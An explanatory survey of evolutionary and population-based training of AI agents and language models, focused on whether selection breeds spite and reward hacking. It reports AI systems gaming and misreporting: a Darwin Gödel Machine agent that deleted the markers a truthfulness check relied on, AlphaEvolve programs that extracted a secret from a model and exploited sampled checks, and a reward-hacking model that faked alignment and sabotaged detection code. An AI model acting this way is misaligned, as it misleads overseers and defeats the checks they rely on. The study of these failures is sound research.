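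A large population protects only against harm aimed at individuals, because an act that takes 2 points from every rival lowers their average by 2, however many there are. Also, n counts only the agents that are compared with one another. If a program runs 1,000 agents but compares them only within fixed groups of five, n is 5.

Whether attacking others helps an agent also depends on how the program chooses parents. In the group of five, the three bystanders outscored the attacker, so a program that copied only the top scorer would never copy the attacker. If a program keeps the top 20 agents, the agent in 21st place gains by pushing the 20th below it, but not by hurting the 50th.

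Even a fixed pass mark does not fully remove the incentive to harm rivals. Suppose the program draws parents evenly from all agents that score at least 18 and keeps the population at five. The attack pushes the victim below the mark, which raises the attacker's expected share of the next generation from one fifth to one quarter. The incentive disappears only if the number of copies an agent leaves does not depend on how the others do.

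### Population-based training

In population-based training, agents often work separately, so ranking them gives them no way to gain by harming each other. The method addresses a practical problem. Training a neural network depends on settings that engineers usually fix in advance, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the parameters. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, let these settings evolve while the networks learned. One version for game-playing agents works like this:

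1. Start between 10 and 80 agents with different parameters and settings.
2. Train each agent by gradient steps, and record its average reward over its last ten games.
3. Once an agent has trained for long enough since its last comparison (1 to 10 million steps), rank it against the population.
4. If it is in the bottom 20%, replace its parameters and settings with those of a random agent from the top 20%.
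5. Multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, then resume training.

The agents do not wait for one another, so there are no generations. On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game worlds, a population of 40 agents reached a final score of 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for 40 agents with randomly chosen settings and no copying. Populations of ten or fewer gave poorer and more variable results. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute this to the method copying whichever agents are currently ahead, which soon leaves a small population without alternatives.

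An agent that copies another's parameters also copies everything the other has learned. In the Price equation, what an agent learns between copying events belongs to the transmission term, because it changes the trait between parent and offspring. Selection then determines which learned habits spread. One advantage of the method is that one agent's lucky discovery soon spreads to the whole population, but a lucky exploit would spread the same way.

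Population-based training had its best-known successes in games before 2020. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) write in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* that it has seen little use in post-training, the stage in which developers refine a language model after its general training on text. They tried it on populations of eight small Qwen3.5 models, which learned puzzles, mathematics and everyday computer tasks from automatically checked answers. A model far behind the best one copied a strong model, while one only slightly behind kept its parameters but got new settings.

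On the puzzles, the population averaged 77.6% on test questions, compared with 75.4% for eight models trained independently. The gap was much larger when training began with badly chosen settings, with the population at 76.4% and the independent models at 40.9%. Copying models without mutating their settings reached 70.1%, so most of this gain came from replacing failing models with better ones.

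Some of the gain may not reflect better learning. The program could also change the evaluation temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, without changing the training temperature. A model could therefore win a comparison because it was tested under better settings. The final test also used each model's current settings, while the independently trained models kept theirs fixed.

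A population of eight is small enough for selection to favour the harmful act in the example above. But these models worked on their tasks separately and could not lower each other's scores. Some of them learned to write and run code, so this would change if they could reach the shared storage where the program keeps every model's score.

Xu and colleagues list other recent population methods. PopuLoRA evolves a population of teacher models alongside a population of students. Several others evolve a model's prompt or the program that runs it, without changing the model's parameters. This survey covers published research, so it doesn't show what the largest developers do internally.

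### Capture the flag

Agents that play with and against each other can affect one another's scores. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018, published in *Science* in 2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained a population of 30 agents to play a team game from the shooter Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. Players can tag opponents, and a tagged player drops any flag it is carrying and is sent back to its own base.

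Agents rewarded only for winning a five-minute match learned nothing, because a single result gives little information about which of thousands of actions helped. The researchers therefore gave each agent an internal reward, with its own weight for each of 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Gradient training taught the agent to collect this internal reward, while selection between agents depended on winning. From time to time, the program used two agents' ratings to estimate how likely a team of copies of one was to beat a team of copies of the other. An agent with a low estimated chance of winning received the better agent's parameters, reward weights and settings. Each inherited reward weight then had a 5% chance of moving up or down by a fifth.

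Early in training, agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Over 450,000 games, this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty when an opponent captured the flag both doubled. Agents often followed their teammates midway through training but later mostly stopped, and they defended their home base more towards the end.

Tagging opponents helps a team win in this game, where every win is someone else's loss, so a growing reward for tagging does not show that the agents would attack others where it brought no advantage. Doubling the reward's weight also takes only four upward mutations of 20%, which together multiply it by 2.07. In a population of 30, drift alone could spread some of these mutations.

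Although the program ranked agents individually, an agent had little to gain by sabotaging its teammate, because a loss would lower both teammates' ratings and raise those of their opponents, who were also competing to be copied. Agents trained this way also worked well with human partners they had never met. In the tournament, people beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams won about 5% of the time. Two professional game testers won 25% of their games against one pair of agents when they were allowed to talk to each other and practise against that pair for 12 hours.

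### Competition without breeding

Competition can shape behaviour even when training does not copy the winners. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how the AI system AlphaStar was trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent learned by gradient training against opponents from the population, and the training described does not replace weak agents with altered copies of strong ones. AlphaStar is nonetheless often described as population-based training, and Xu and colleagues count it among that method's successes.

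StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. An agent that plays only against itself may go round the circle indefinitely, forgetting how to beat strategies it has abandoned. The researchers therefore built a league that also contained frozen copies of earlier agents. Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, played 35% of their games against current main agents and half against past players, chosen mostly for difficulty. If x is the share of games that an agent wins against some opponent, it meets that opponent with a probability proportional to

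**(1 − x)^p**

where p controls how strongly the program favours hard opponents. With p = 2, for example, an opponent that the agent beats half of the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

Three other agents, the main exploiters, trained only against the main agents to find their weaknesses. Once an exploiter could beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or had run out of time, the program added a frozen copy of it to the league and reset the exploiter to its starting point, a network that imitated human players. Six league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

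In smaller experiments on a single map, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 284-point lead wins about 84% of games. After 44 days, the full league had almost 900 players, and the main agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

The exploiters, which the researchers had assigned to attack weaknesses, learned narrow strategies that worked against particular opponents, while the main agents became harder to exploit. Both kinds were rewarded for winning, so the difference came largely from whom they played and how often they were reset.

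OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment had no breeding either. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, the paper on the experiment, reports that it used self-play, with neither population-based training nor evolved rewards. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), one team had to stay out of the other's sight in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. The teams went through six stages:

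1. Seekers chased hiders around the arena.
2. Hiders built shelters out of boxes.
3. Seekers used ramps to climb into the shelters.
4. Hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them in place.
5. Seekers climbed from the locked ramps onto a box and rode it to the shelter.
6. Hiders locked every box before building their shelter.

The technology site Packt Hub reports that hiders learned to lock the ramps about 10 million games after seekers began using them, and that agents learned to ride on boxes after 380 million games in total. Agents could ride boxes because they moved by applying force to themselves, which still worked when they stood on a box and held on to it. In rare runs, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly, which the researchers stopped by penalising agents for leaving the play area. OpenAI wrote that it "did not know our environment supported" some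 of the strategies.

These exploits resemble those of evolved creatures, but they arose through gradient training alone. Sims had to repair his simulator when his creatures exploited an error, whereas competition taught the hiders to block box riding because it made them lose. But competition trains agents to counter only the exploits that hurt them, and it rewarded neither team for making the other's play more realistic.

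### Could ranking produce a motive to harm?

Schaffer uses "spiteful" to describe how an agent acts, whereas Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, use it to describe a motive. They call an agent spiteful if it wants, at least under some conditions, to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. They work on conflict between AI systems, and worry that a spiteful AI would be less averse to conflict, because it would value its opponent's losses, and so would be less willing to settle.

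Ranking agents against one another may be one way that training produces a desire to hurt other agents. If training keeps the agent with the highest score, hurting the others makes an agent more likely to be kept, so a desire to hurt them leads directly to behaviour that training rewards.

Spite can also benefit an agent because others know about it. Suppose two agents must agree on how to divide 10 points, and both get nothing if they fail. An agent known to prefer getting nothing to accepting an unfair share can expect a fair offer. Training on such bargains could favour vengeful agents even if they never have to retaliate. An AI might also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate when retaliating doesn't benefit them.

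Agents could also take a useful habit of punishing cheats too far. Macé and colleagues note that if a severe threat deters everyone during training, no agent ever carries it out, so training cannot penalise its severity.

Ranking agents against one another gives more reason to expect harmful behaviour than a harmful motive. An agent that hurts rivals in order to win can score as well as one that enjoys hurting them, just as "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward in CoinRun. A useful test would train agents under ranking, then score each one only on its own results and lower its score when it harms others. Agents that kept attacking before they had time to learn the new rules would have a disposition to harm that outlasted its benefit. That disposition could still be a habit rather than a motive, so it would not establish spite in Macé and colleagues' sense. They call for better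 tests to distinguish spite from justified punishment.

Macé and colleagues propose ways to reduce spite, including selecting agents on absolute instead of relative performance, replacing some zero-sum games in training, and rewarding agents for benefiting others. One objection is that an AI known to be less spiteful might get worse deals from hostile AIs. They expect this effect to be small, because other AIs may not know how spiteful the AI is, or may already have committed to a bargaining strategy. They are less sure that the remedies would work, because that depends on whether preferences formed early in training survive to the end.

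### Evolving rewards for cooperation

Rewards for benefiting others can evolve. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) evolved agents for two games in which the group does badly if its members play selfishly. In Cleanup, five agents collect apples that grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. Cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples, so agents that pick them too quickly destroy the supply. In both games, an agent can also give up 1 point to tag another, which then loses 50.

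Population-based training selected among 50 agents, whose behaviour came from ordinary gradient training. Some agents also had a reward network, a tiny neural network that turned the players' recent successes into an extra reward:

**total reward = own reward + u(all players' recent rewards)**

Here u is the reward network's output. Each past reward faded by 2.5% per step, so its influence halved about every 27 steps. The network's parameters evolved but did not change during a game. Depending on these parameters, other agents' success could raise an agent's u, lower it or have no effect on it.

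The researchers compared several ways of matching players and assigning reward networks:

| Matching | Reward network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | No reward in Cleanup; about 400 apples in Harvest, as when everyone picks as fast as possible |
| Random | One per agent | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| With similarly cooperative agents | None | No better than random matching without a network |
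| With similarly cooperative agents | One per agent | Very high scores in both games |
| Random | One shared by all five players | As high as with cooperative matching and individual networks |

With random matching, individual reward networks evolved to be selfish. When a network made its agent clean the water, the other four players got more apples, but the agent itself had less time to pick them. Matching cooperators with each other changes this, because an agent that cleans then benefits from its partners' cleaning. Relatedness had much the same effect among the Lausanne robots.

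However, matching alone was not enough, probably because the agents also learn through gradient training. An agent without a reward network earns nothing for cleaning, so gradient training trains it to stop, even if it inherited a tendency to clean. A reward network can keep rewarding the agent for cleaning throughout its training.

The successful matching scheme also relied on information that agents may not have. In Cleanup, the researchers ranked agents by how long they had spent cleaning in the last game, a measure that agents could raise only by cleaning. In Harvest, they treated an agent as more cooperative if it had earned less than the other players, so an agent that was merely bad at finding apples would also look cooperative.

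Sharing a reward network worked without such information. In each game, the program gave all five players the same reward network but different behaviour networks. It selected behaviour networks on each player's own score and reward networks on the group's total. The reward networks still competed with one another to be copied, but a reward network could not gain by making one player exploit the rest, because the other players' losses also counted against it.

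Tagging takes 1 point from the tagger and 50 from the victim. In a population of 50 ranked individually, each tag lowers the other agents' average by 50/49, or about 1.02 points, so the tagger gains slightly relative to them. If a reward network is instead selected on the group's total, each tag lowers that total by 51 points.

In Harvest, agents with individual reward networks tagged more than those with shared networks based on recent rewards. This fits the theory, but the predicted advantage of 0.02 points per tag is so small that ordinary variation in scores would probably hide it. Agents also tagged more when a shared network used players' expected rewards instead of their recent ones, even though evolution still selected that network on the group's total. Wang and colleagues found that this version was less stable, probably because agents first had to learn to predict their rewards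 accurately. Selecting for the group's benefit therefore did not guarantee peaceful behaviour when agents learned from poor information.

Evolution also produced different rewards in the two games. In Cleanup, it seems to have been enough for agents to find other players' success rewarding. The reward networks for Harvest were more complicated, perhaps because agents also had to discourage each other from taking too many apples. In both games, every agent knew exactly what the others earned. Wang and colleagues suggested making this information noisy or letting agents deceive one another, which would give a selfish agent a way to profit from its partners' concern for its success.

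## Does evolution game its score more than gradient training does?

Population-based training shapes an agent through both selection and gradient training, so it is hard to tell which of them led the agent to exploit a flaw in its reward. Evolution strategies allow a cleaner comparison with reinforcement learning, the usual gradient-based way to train a model from rewards, because both can train the same language model on the same reward. In one small test of both methods, only reinforcement learning produced reward hacking. But systems that evolve programs with the help of a language model often exploit faulty checks, so the advantage of evolution strategies, if real, does not extend to evolution in general.

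### What evolution strategies maximise

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used evolution strategies on language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each round works like this:

1. Make N copies of the model and add random noise to every parameter of each copy. A setting called σ controls the size of the noise.
2. Let each copy answer the training questions, and record its reward.
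3. Subtract the average reward from each copy's reward and divide by the standard deviation. Call the result Z.
4. Move the original model towards the copies with a positive Z and away from those with a negative Z, then discard the copies.

The update is

**new θ = θ + α × average(Z × ε)**

Here θ is the full list of the model's parameters, ε is the noise added to a copy before scaling by σ, α is the learning rate, and the average runs over the N copies. Repeating this update raises

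**J(θ) = average of R(θ + σε) over all possible noise ε**

where R is the reward. J is the average reward of a cloud of models centred on θ. Reinforcement learning works on a single model. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard version for language models, the model gives several responses to the same question, and gradient steps make the above-average responses more likely.

Suppose an honest way of doing a task earns 1 point in every noisy copy of a model. An exploit earns 3 points, but it works in only a share *q* of the copies, and the rest earn nothing. Copies centred on the exploit average 3*q* points, so they beat copies centred on the honest method only if *q* is above one third. For a method that scores one model at a time, the exploit scores 3 points whatever *q* is. An exploit that works in 90% of copies averages 2.7 points, so evolution strategies would still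 move towards it, as reinforcement learning would.

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, tested whether evolution strategies find sturdier networks. They trained controllers with about 167,000 parameters to make a simulated humanoid walk, using evolution strategies, a genetic algorithm and a reinforcement-learning method called TRPO. They took ten networks of similar skill from each method, made 1,000 noisy copies of each network, and divided the copies' median score by the original's score. Networks from evolution strategies kept significantly more of their performance than networks from the other two methods.

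The genetic algorithm came last, behind reinforcement learning, even when the researchers tested it with only the small mutations used in its training. Those mutations were about a ninth as large as the noise in evolution strategies, because larger ones usually ruined the offspring. Any protection against fragile exploits therefore comes from averaging scores over a wide range of perturbed parameters, not from mutation and selection alone.

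The size of the noise also affects where the search settles. On a simple map of scores shaped like a ring around a worthless hole, a wide cloud settled with its centre in the hole, because most of the copies around it scored well. A narrow cloud stopped at the edge of the hole, as ordinary gradient-following did. The wide cloud's result is a warning because developers would normally deploy the model at the centre, and the procedure Qiu and colleagues used never scores that model during training.

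*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) proves that, as the population grows, the evolution strategies update becomes the same as one from finite differences, a textbook way of estimating a gradient by changing the parameters slightly and seeing how the score changes. This result and that of Lehman, Chen and colleagues can both be true, because the proof uses the same random noise for both methods, whereas Lehman, Chen and colleagues contrasted a wide cloud with tiny changes.

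Robustness to parameter noise may also have little to do with robustness in new situations, a question that Lehman, Chen and colleagues left open. For example, an evolution strategy found the Q*bert exploit, but the exploit failed in most tests that changed only how long the agent waited.

### A test on short answers

To compare the two methods for reward hacking, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions briefly. The reward was

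**R = −|length of the response − length of the shortest correct answer|**

This reward does not depend on whether the response is correct. For "3 + 5", any single character earns the maximum. The researchers trained on only two questions and tested on eight others, with 20 responses to each. They ran every setting four times for 1,000 rounds. The evolution strategy used 30 copies, and GRPO used 30 responses per question.

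Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a weight, β, multiplied by the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's responses have changed. With β at 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced models that hacked the reward by answering in short strings of nonsense symbols. Larger values of β prevented this. The evolution strategy had no penalty, and none of its models hacked the reward.

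The evolved models also changed less for about the same reward. With σ at 0.0015, their average reward was 0.919 and their divergence 0.81, compared with 0.911 and 1.59 for GRPO with β at 0.0167. Qiu and colleagues left models that hacked the reward out of the averages.

They suggest two reasons for the difference. First, the evolution strategy favours models whose neighbours in the cloud of noisy copies also score well, and a hacked model may have few such neighbours. Second, the two methods add randomness in different places. GRPO picks every word or symbol partly at random, so it has many chances to produce a nonsense symbol that happens to score well, and training then makes that symbol more likely. Each copy in the evolution strategy always gives its most probable response, so it can produce nonsense only if the noise in its weights has made nonsense most probable.

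This is weak evidence that evolution strategies resist hacking. The two settings that reached a high reward had eight runs in total, and seeing no hacks in eight runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 31%. GRPO reached similar rewards only at the highest learning rate tested, so its hacking may be partly due to that learning rate.

The exploit also earned no more reward than the intended behaviour: a model that answers "8" gets the same reward as one that answers with a stray symbol, as with the two goals in CoinRun. The evolution strategy therefore never had to give up reward to avoid the exploit. The test shows which of two equally rewarded solutions each method tends to reach. A better test of the argument about clouds would use an exploit that earns more reward than the intended behaviour, and would vary how much noise the exploit can withstand.

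### What later tests found

Qiu and colleagues also reported that evolution strategies improved ordinary performance much more than GRPO did. In Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models, and GRPO raised it by about 21. The researchers used 200 training puzzles and 30 copies of each model.

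When researchers repeated this comparison in 2026, the advantage shrank or reversed. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used Qiu's implementation of evolution strategies on two small models and found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by a few points. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found evolution strategies slightly ahead on all four tasks when run for 300 rounds.

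| Study | Model | Countdown accuracy, evolution strategies | Countdown accuracy, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 15.2% | 37.6% |
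| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 78.6% | 74.5% |

On the same small Qwen model, GRPO scored nearly four times as high in one laboratory as in the other. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from differences in how each team implemented GRPO, chose its settings or evaluated the models. If those differences affect accuracy this much, they could also determine whether GRPO hacks a reward, so another team needs to repeat the result on short answers.

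No one seems to have repeated the reward-hacking comparison with more questions and an exploit that earns more reward. Larger tests have so far studied other things. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, which reduces the computation needed to generate the noise by building it from small matrices. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) compared a variant with the original in 14 settings, using models of up to 14 billion parameters. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) compared evolution strategies with reinforcement learning on whether at least one of several attempts at a mathematics problem succeeds.

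### Drift in a trained model

The 2026 studies did find a side effect that bears on dispositions, which is that evolution strategies can worsen a model's performance on tasks outside its training. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning. Under evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to roughly 10% below its best. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

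Hoy and colleagues trained one model on four tasks in turn. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. Evolution strategies did not lower every score, though. On a test of following instructions, the model gained 2.2 points under evolution strategies and lost 1.3 under GRPO.

Their explanation is drift. Most changes to a large model's parameters make no difference to the reward on a given task, so in those directions the update is just an average of random noise. The parameters then wander, and the expected squared distance from the starting model is about

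**α² × d × T / N**

where d is the number of parameters and T the number of rounds. With α at 0.00075, 4 billion parameters, 100 rounds and 30 copies, this gives a distance of about 87. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3. After 400 rounds the formula gives 173, and they measured 173.0. Nearly all of the model's movement was therefore the kind that would have happened without any selection. GRPO moved the model only about a hundredth as far.

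A habit that the reward does not test, such as refusing dangerous requests, could gradually disappear during this drift even if losing it brought no advantage. This is a conjecture, because these studies measured knowledge and skills, not such habits. Using more copies would reduce the drift, because the squared distance is inversely proportional to the number of copies, N.

Random drift could also make hacking harder to detect from a model's parameters. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the main direction of the parameter changes stays steady in clean reinforcement-learning runs but turns sharply in runs where the model hacks the reward. A monitor for such turns might not work under evolution strategies, because the drift would hide them.

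### When a language model writes the mutations

Other systems evolve code instead of the language model's parameters. The model acts as the mutation operator and, unlike random noise, can read the code, guess what will raise the score and write a change for that purpose.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code. It starts with one agent, made of a fixed language model and some simple code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each step, the program picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent edits its own code to make an improvement based on its test logs, and the program tests the resulting agent on programming tasks. Any new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

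After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Most of the improvement seems to be real skill, because the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which had played no part in its selection. The best agent from the Polyglot run gained much less on SWE-bench, reaching 24.5%.

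Selection can also inflate the best agent's score without any cheating, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. In the Polyglot run, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that the program used to compare agents, about 7 points more than on the full benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to fix a fault in the agents. The language model sometimes wrote out a false record of using a tool when its input grew very long, for example reporting that it had run a set of tests and that all had passed. The researchers scored new agents on how well they avoided this, using three programming tasks and an automatic check of the logs. Evolution found ways to reduce the false reports. However, one agent earned a high score without becoming more truthful, by removing the markers that the check used to detect false reports.

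This exploit probably came more from the mutation operator than from long selection. An agent that has read its own logs can find out what the check looks for and disable the check in a single step, whereas Ofria's digital organisms needed many generations to get past a filter. Selection would still help the exploit spread.

The agents could not edit the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive, but they could edit the code that produced the logs, which in this case was enough to inflate their scores. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution by the performance of a whole clade (an agent and its descendants). Using clade performance would not remove such an exploit, because descendants that inherit the altered code would have inflated scores too.

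AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, keeps its scoring code entirely out of reach. A user supplies a problem, a simple starting program and a scoring program, and language models repeatedly rewrite the better-scoring candidates. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on several, but the paper also reports what it calls a "cheating phenomenon".

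One common weakness was a check that tested a condition only at sample points. If a function has to be positive everywhere and the check looks at 1,000 points, a function that dips below zero between them will pass. For a problem about moving a large solid shape through a bent corridor, the researchers therefore counted only the parts of the shape that provably stayed inside. This stricter check can undercount good work (the best shape had a guaranteed volume of 1.81, but they estimated its true volume at 1.84), but it prevents a solution from scoring higher by breaking the condition between sample points.

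Another experiment used a cheap language model as part of the score. Evolved programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function, and could pay to question the model, which had been given the function and told not to reveal it. The programs evolved questions that got the model to reveal the function anyway, and the best programs were simply those that did so fastest. The researchers then limited the model to answering yes or no. This stopped the programs from extracting the function, but the model's answers were often wrong, which made the score noisier.

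A similar pressure produced a useful result in a logic puzzle, where programs had to find a prize by questioning guards played by cheap language models. One program found a perfect strategy, which should have earned $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the guards misinterpreted its convoluted questions. Later versions reworded the questions and reached $94. The programs in both experiments adapted to the weaknesses of a cheap model, but this defeated the purpose of the task only in the first experiment.

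The score also shaped AlphaEvolve's results more than the instructions did. For a tiling problem on an *n* by *n* grid, the researchers asked for a method that worked for every *n*, but scored it only when *n* was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found the best possible tilings for perfect squares, but its results for other sizes were inconsistent.

Mathematicians outside the company had similar trouble. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 of them through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months, and describe reward hacking as a frequent failure. One program left the scoring code untouched but returned an object that misreported its own length. A second AI checked each setup for known weaknesses before the run and caught many problems, but new exploits still emerged during evolution. One participant said that runs that seemed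 to be going well were often cheating. Users typically ran a short trial, looked at pictures of the results, fixed the scoring and started again.

Bäuerle and colleagues do not report what fraction of the experiments contained a hack, and they did not run a reinforcement-learning system on the same problems. Their study shows that evolving code with a language model produces many cases of gaming, but it does not show whether gradient training would produce fewer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that optimizing too hard for an imperfect score causes problems across several training methods, and also when developers only select among a finished model's responses without further training. The flaw in the score and the amount of search probably matter more than whether the search uses gradients.

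### Does gaming become a wider disposition?

The best-known evidence that gaming a score can lead to other misbehavior comes from reinforcement learning, though an agent that exploits one faulty check might do nothing else wrong. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating was possible.

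The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to earning the reward. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users, and in 12% of trials tried to sabotage code meant to detect reward hacking. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but some misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.

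When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This suggests the wider misbehaviour was a correlated trait. In the human writing that language models learn from, people who cheat often do other bad things, so training that strengthens cheating may strengthen the rest, and permission to cheat seems to weaken that link.

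It is less clear how long such changes last. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) studied models that became broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples. At first, a few good examples seemed to correct them almost immediately, but much of this effect depended on a difference in length between the good and bad responses. Once the researchers removed that difference, they could switch the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. These models had learned from examples rather than by hacking a reward, so the result does not refute Anthropic's, but it does show that a superficial feature of the data can easily mislead.

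No one seems to have published an equivalent test for a model whose parameters evolved. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve cannot supply one, because their language models stay fixed. An exploit there lives in the evolved code, and although descendants can inherit it, it cannot change how the underlying model behaves elsewhere. The same limit applies to a comparison in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), which uses one reward function for both reinforcement learning and an evolutionary search. The evolutionary side breeds written strategies, so it can test how well each method finds loopholes but not what finding them does to a model. (Agents can also pick up cheating from one another, but that is a different process from a habit spreading within one model.)

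Selecting for cheating could also strengthen other misconduct, because an evolved model would start with the same associations between the two as a gradient-trained model. But the spread that Anthropic found might depend on the small, targeted changes that gradient training makes, and evolution strategies change a model very differently.

A fair test would train copies of one model on the same exploitable tasks, some with evolution strategies and some with reinforcement learning, until both groups cheated equally often. It would then compare the two groups on unrelated tasks. The test would also need a third group that went through the same evolutionary updates but with the rewards shuffled among the noisy copies, so that its models drifted about as far as the evolved ones without being selected for cheating. If these models misbehaved on the unrelated tasks as often as the evolved ones,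 the cause would be drift rather than cheating carried over from training.

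## What happens when language-model agents compete for money or approval?

Competition for money can change how a population of language-model agents behaves even if no agent knows money is involved. Pilgrim and colleagues showed this in two small markets where the language model stayed fixed, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and only the agents' instructions evolved. Training on an audience's approval and copying between teammates can also spread bad habits, but neither requires one agent to replace another.

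### A market for arithmetic

Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, all the agents got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Claude created the first 20 prompts by rewriting a plain one that told the agent to submit a numeric answer.

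Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but the agent paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program removed it, picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and had Claude rewrite that survivor's prompt for a new agent.

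In the market that fined errors, an agent gained 100 units for a right answer and lost 400 for a wrong one, so it needed 80% accuracy to break even. In the market that charged for tokens, it broke even at 100 tokens per answer, regardless of answer quality. In the first round, the agents got 37% of answers right and used about 310 tokens per answer, so the average agent lost more than 200 units per answer in either market.

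| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

These are averages over ten runs. Every run with fines ended with higher accuracy than every run with token charges.

With fines, the agents' prompts came to include advice such as "Double-check your calculations". With token charges, they came to include "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Bankruptcy had removed the agents whose prompts led to long answers, and in eight of the ten runs with token charges, the whole final population descended from a single founder. The agents could not have been writing less in order to save money, because neither they nor the model that rewrote their prompts knew the rules of the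 market, and the agents had no feedback or memory of earlier rounds.

The agents still used 160 tokens on average in the last round, which lost them about 60 units. Either the population was still adapting, or rewriting kept producing wordy agents about as fast as bankruptcy removed them.

### How much of the change came from selection?

The runs without selection had no money. Each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, but the rise was not statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for having run 12 such tests (p = 0.117, compared with 0.039 before the correction).

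This result comes from only ten runs, so it is weak evidence that rewriting had no effect. Token use also rose, and both changes would be expected if Claude tends to make instructions more careful when it rewrites them.

Selection probably caused more than half of the 57-point rise in accuracy in the market with fines. Accuracy rose by 29 points without selection, but the program replaced two agents per round in those runs, compared with 0.74 in the market with fines, so a bias in rewriting had far more chances to act. The market with token charges gives clearer evidence of selection's effect, because accuracy and token use both fell there but rose without selection. The effect is least certain for the longer answers in the market with fines. Their final length was not significantly greater than without selection, so rewriting alone might explain it.

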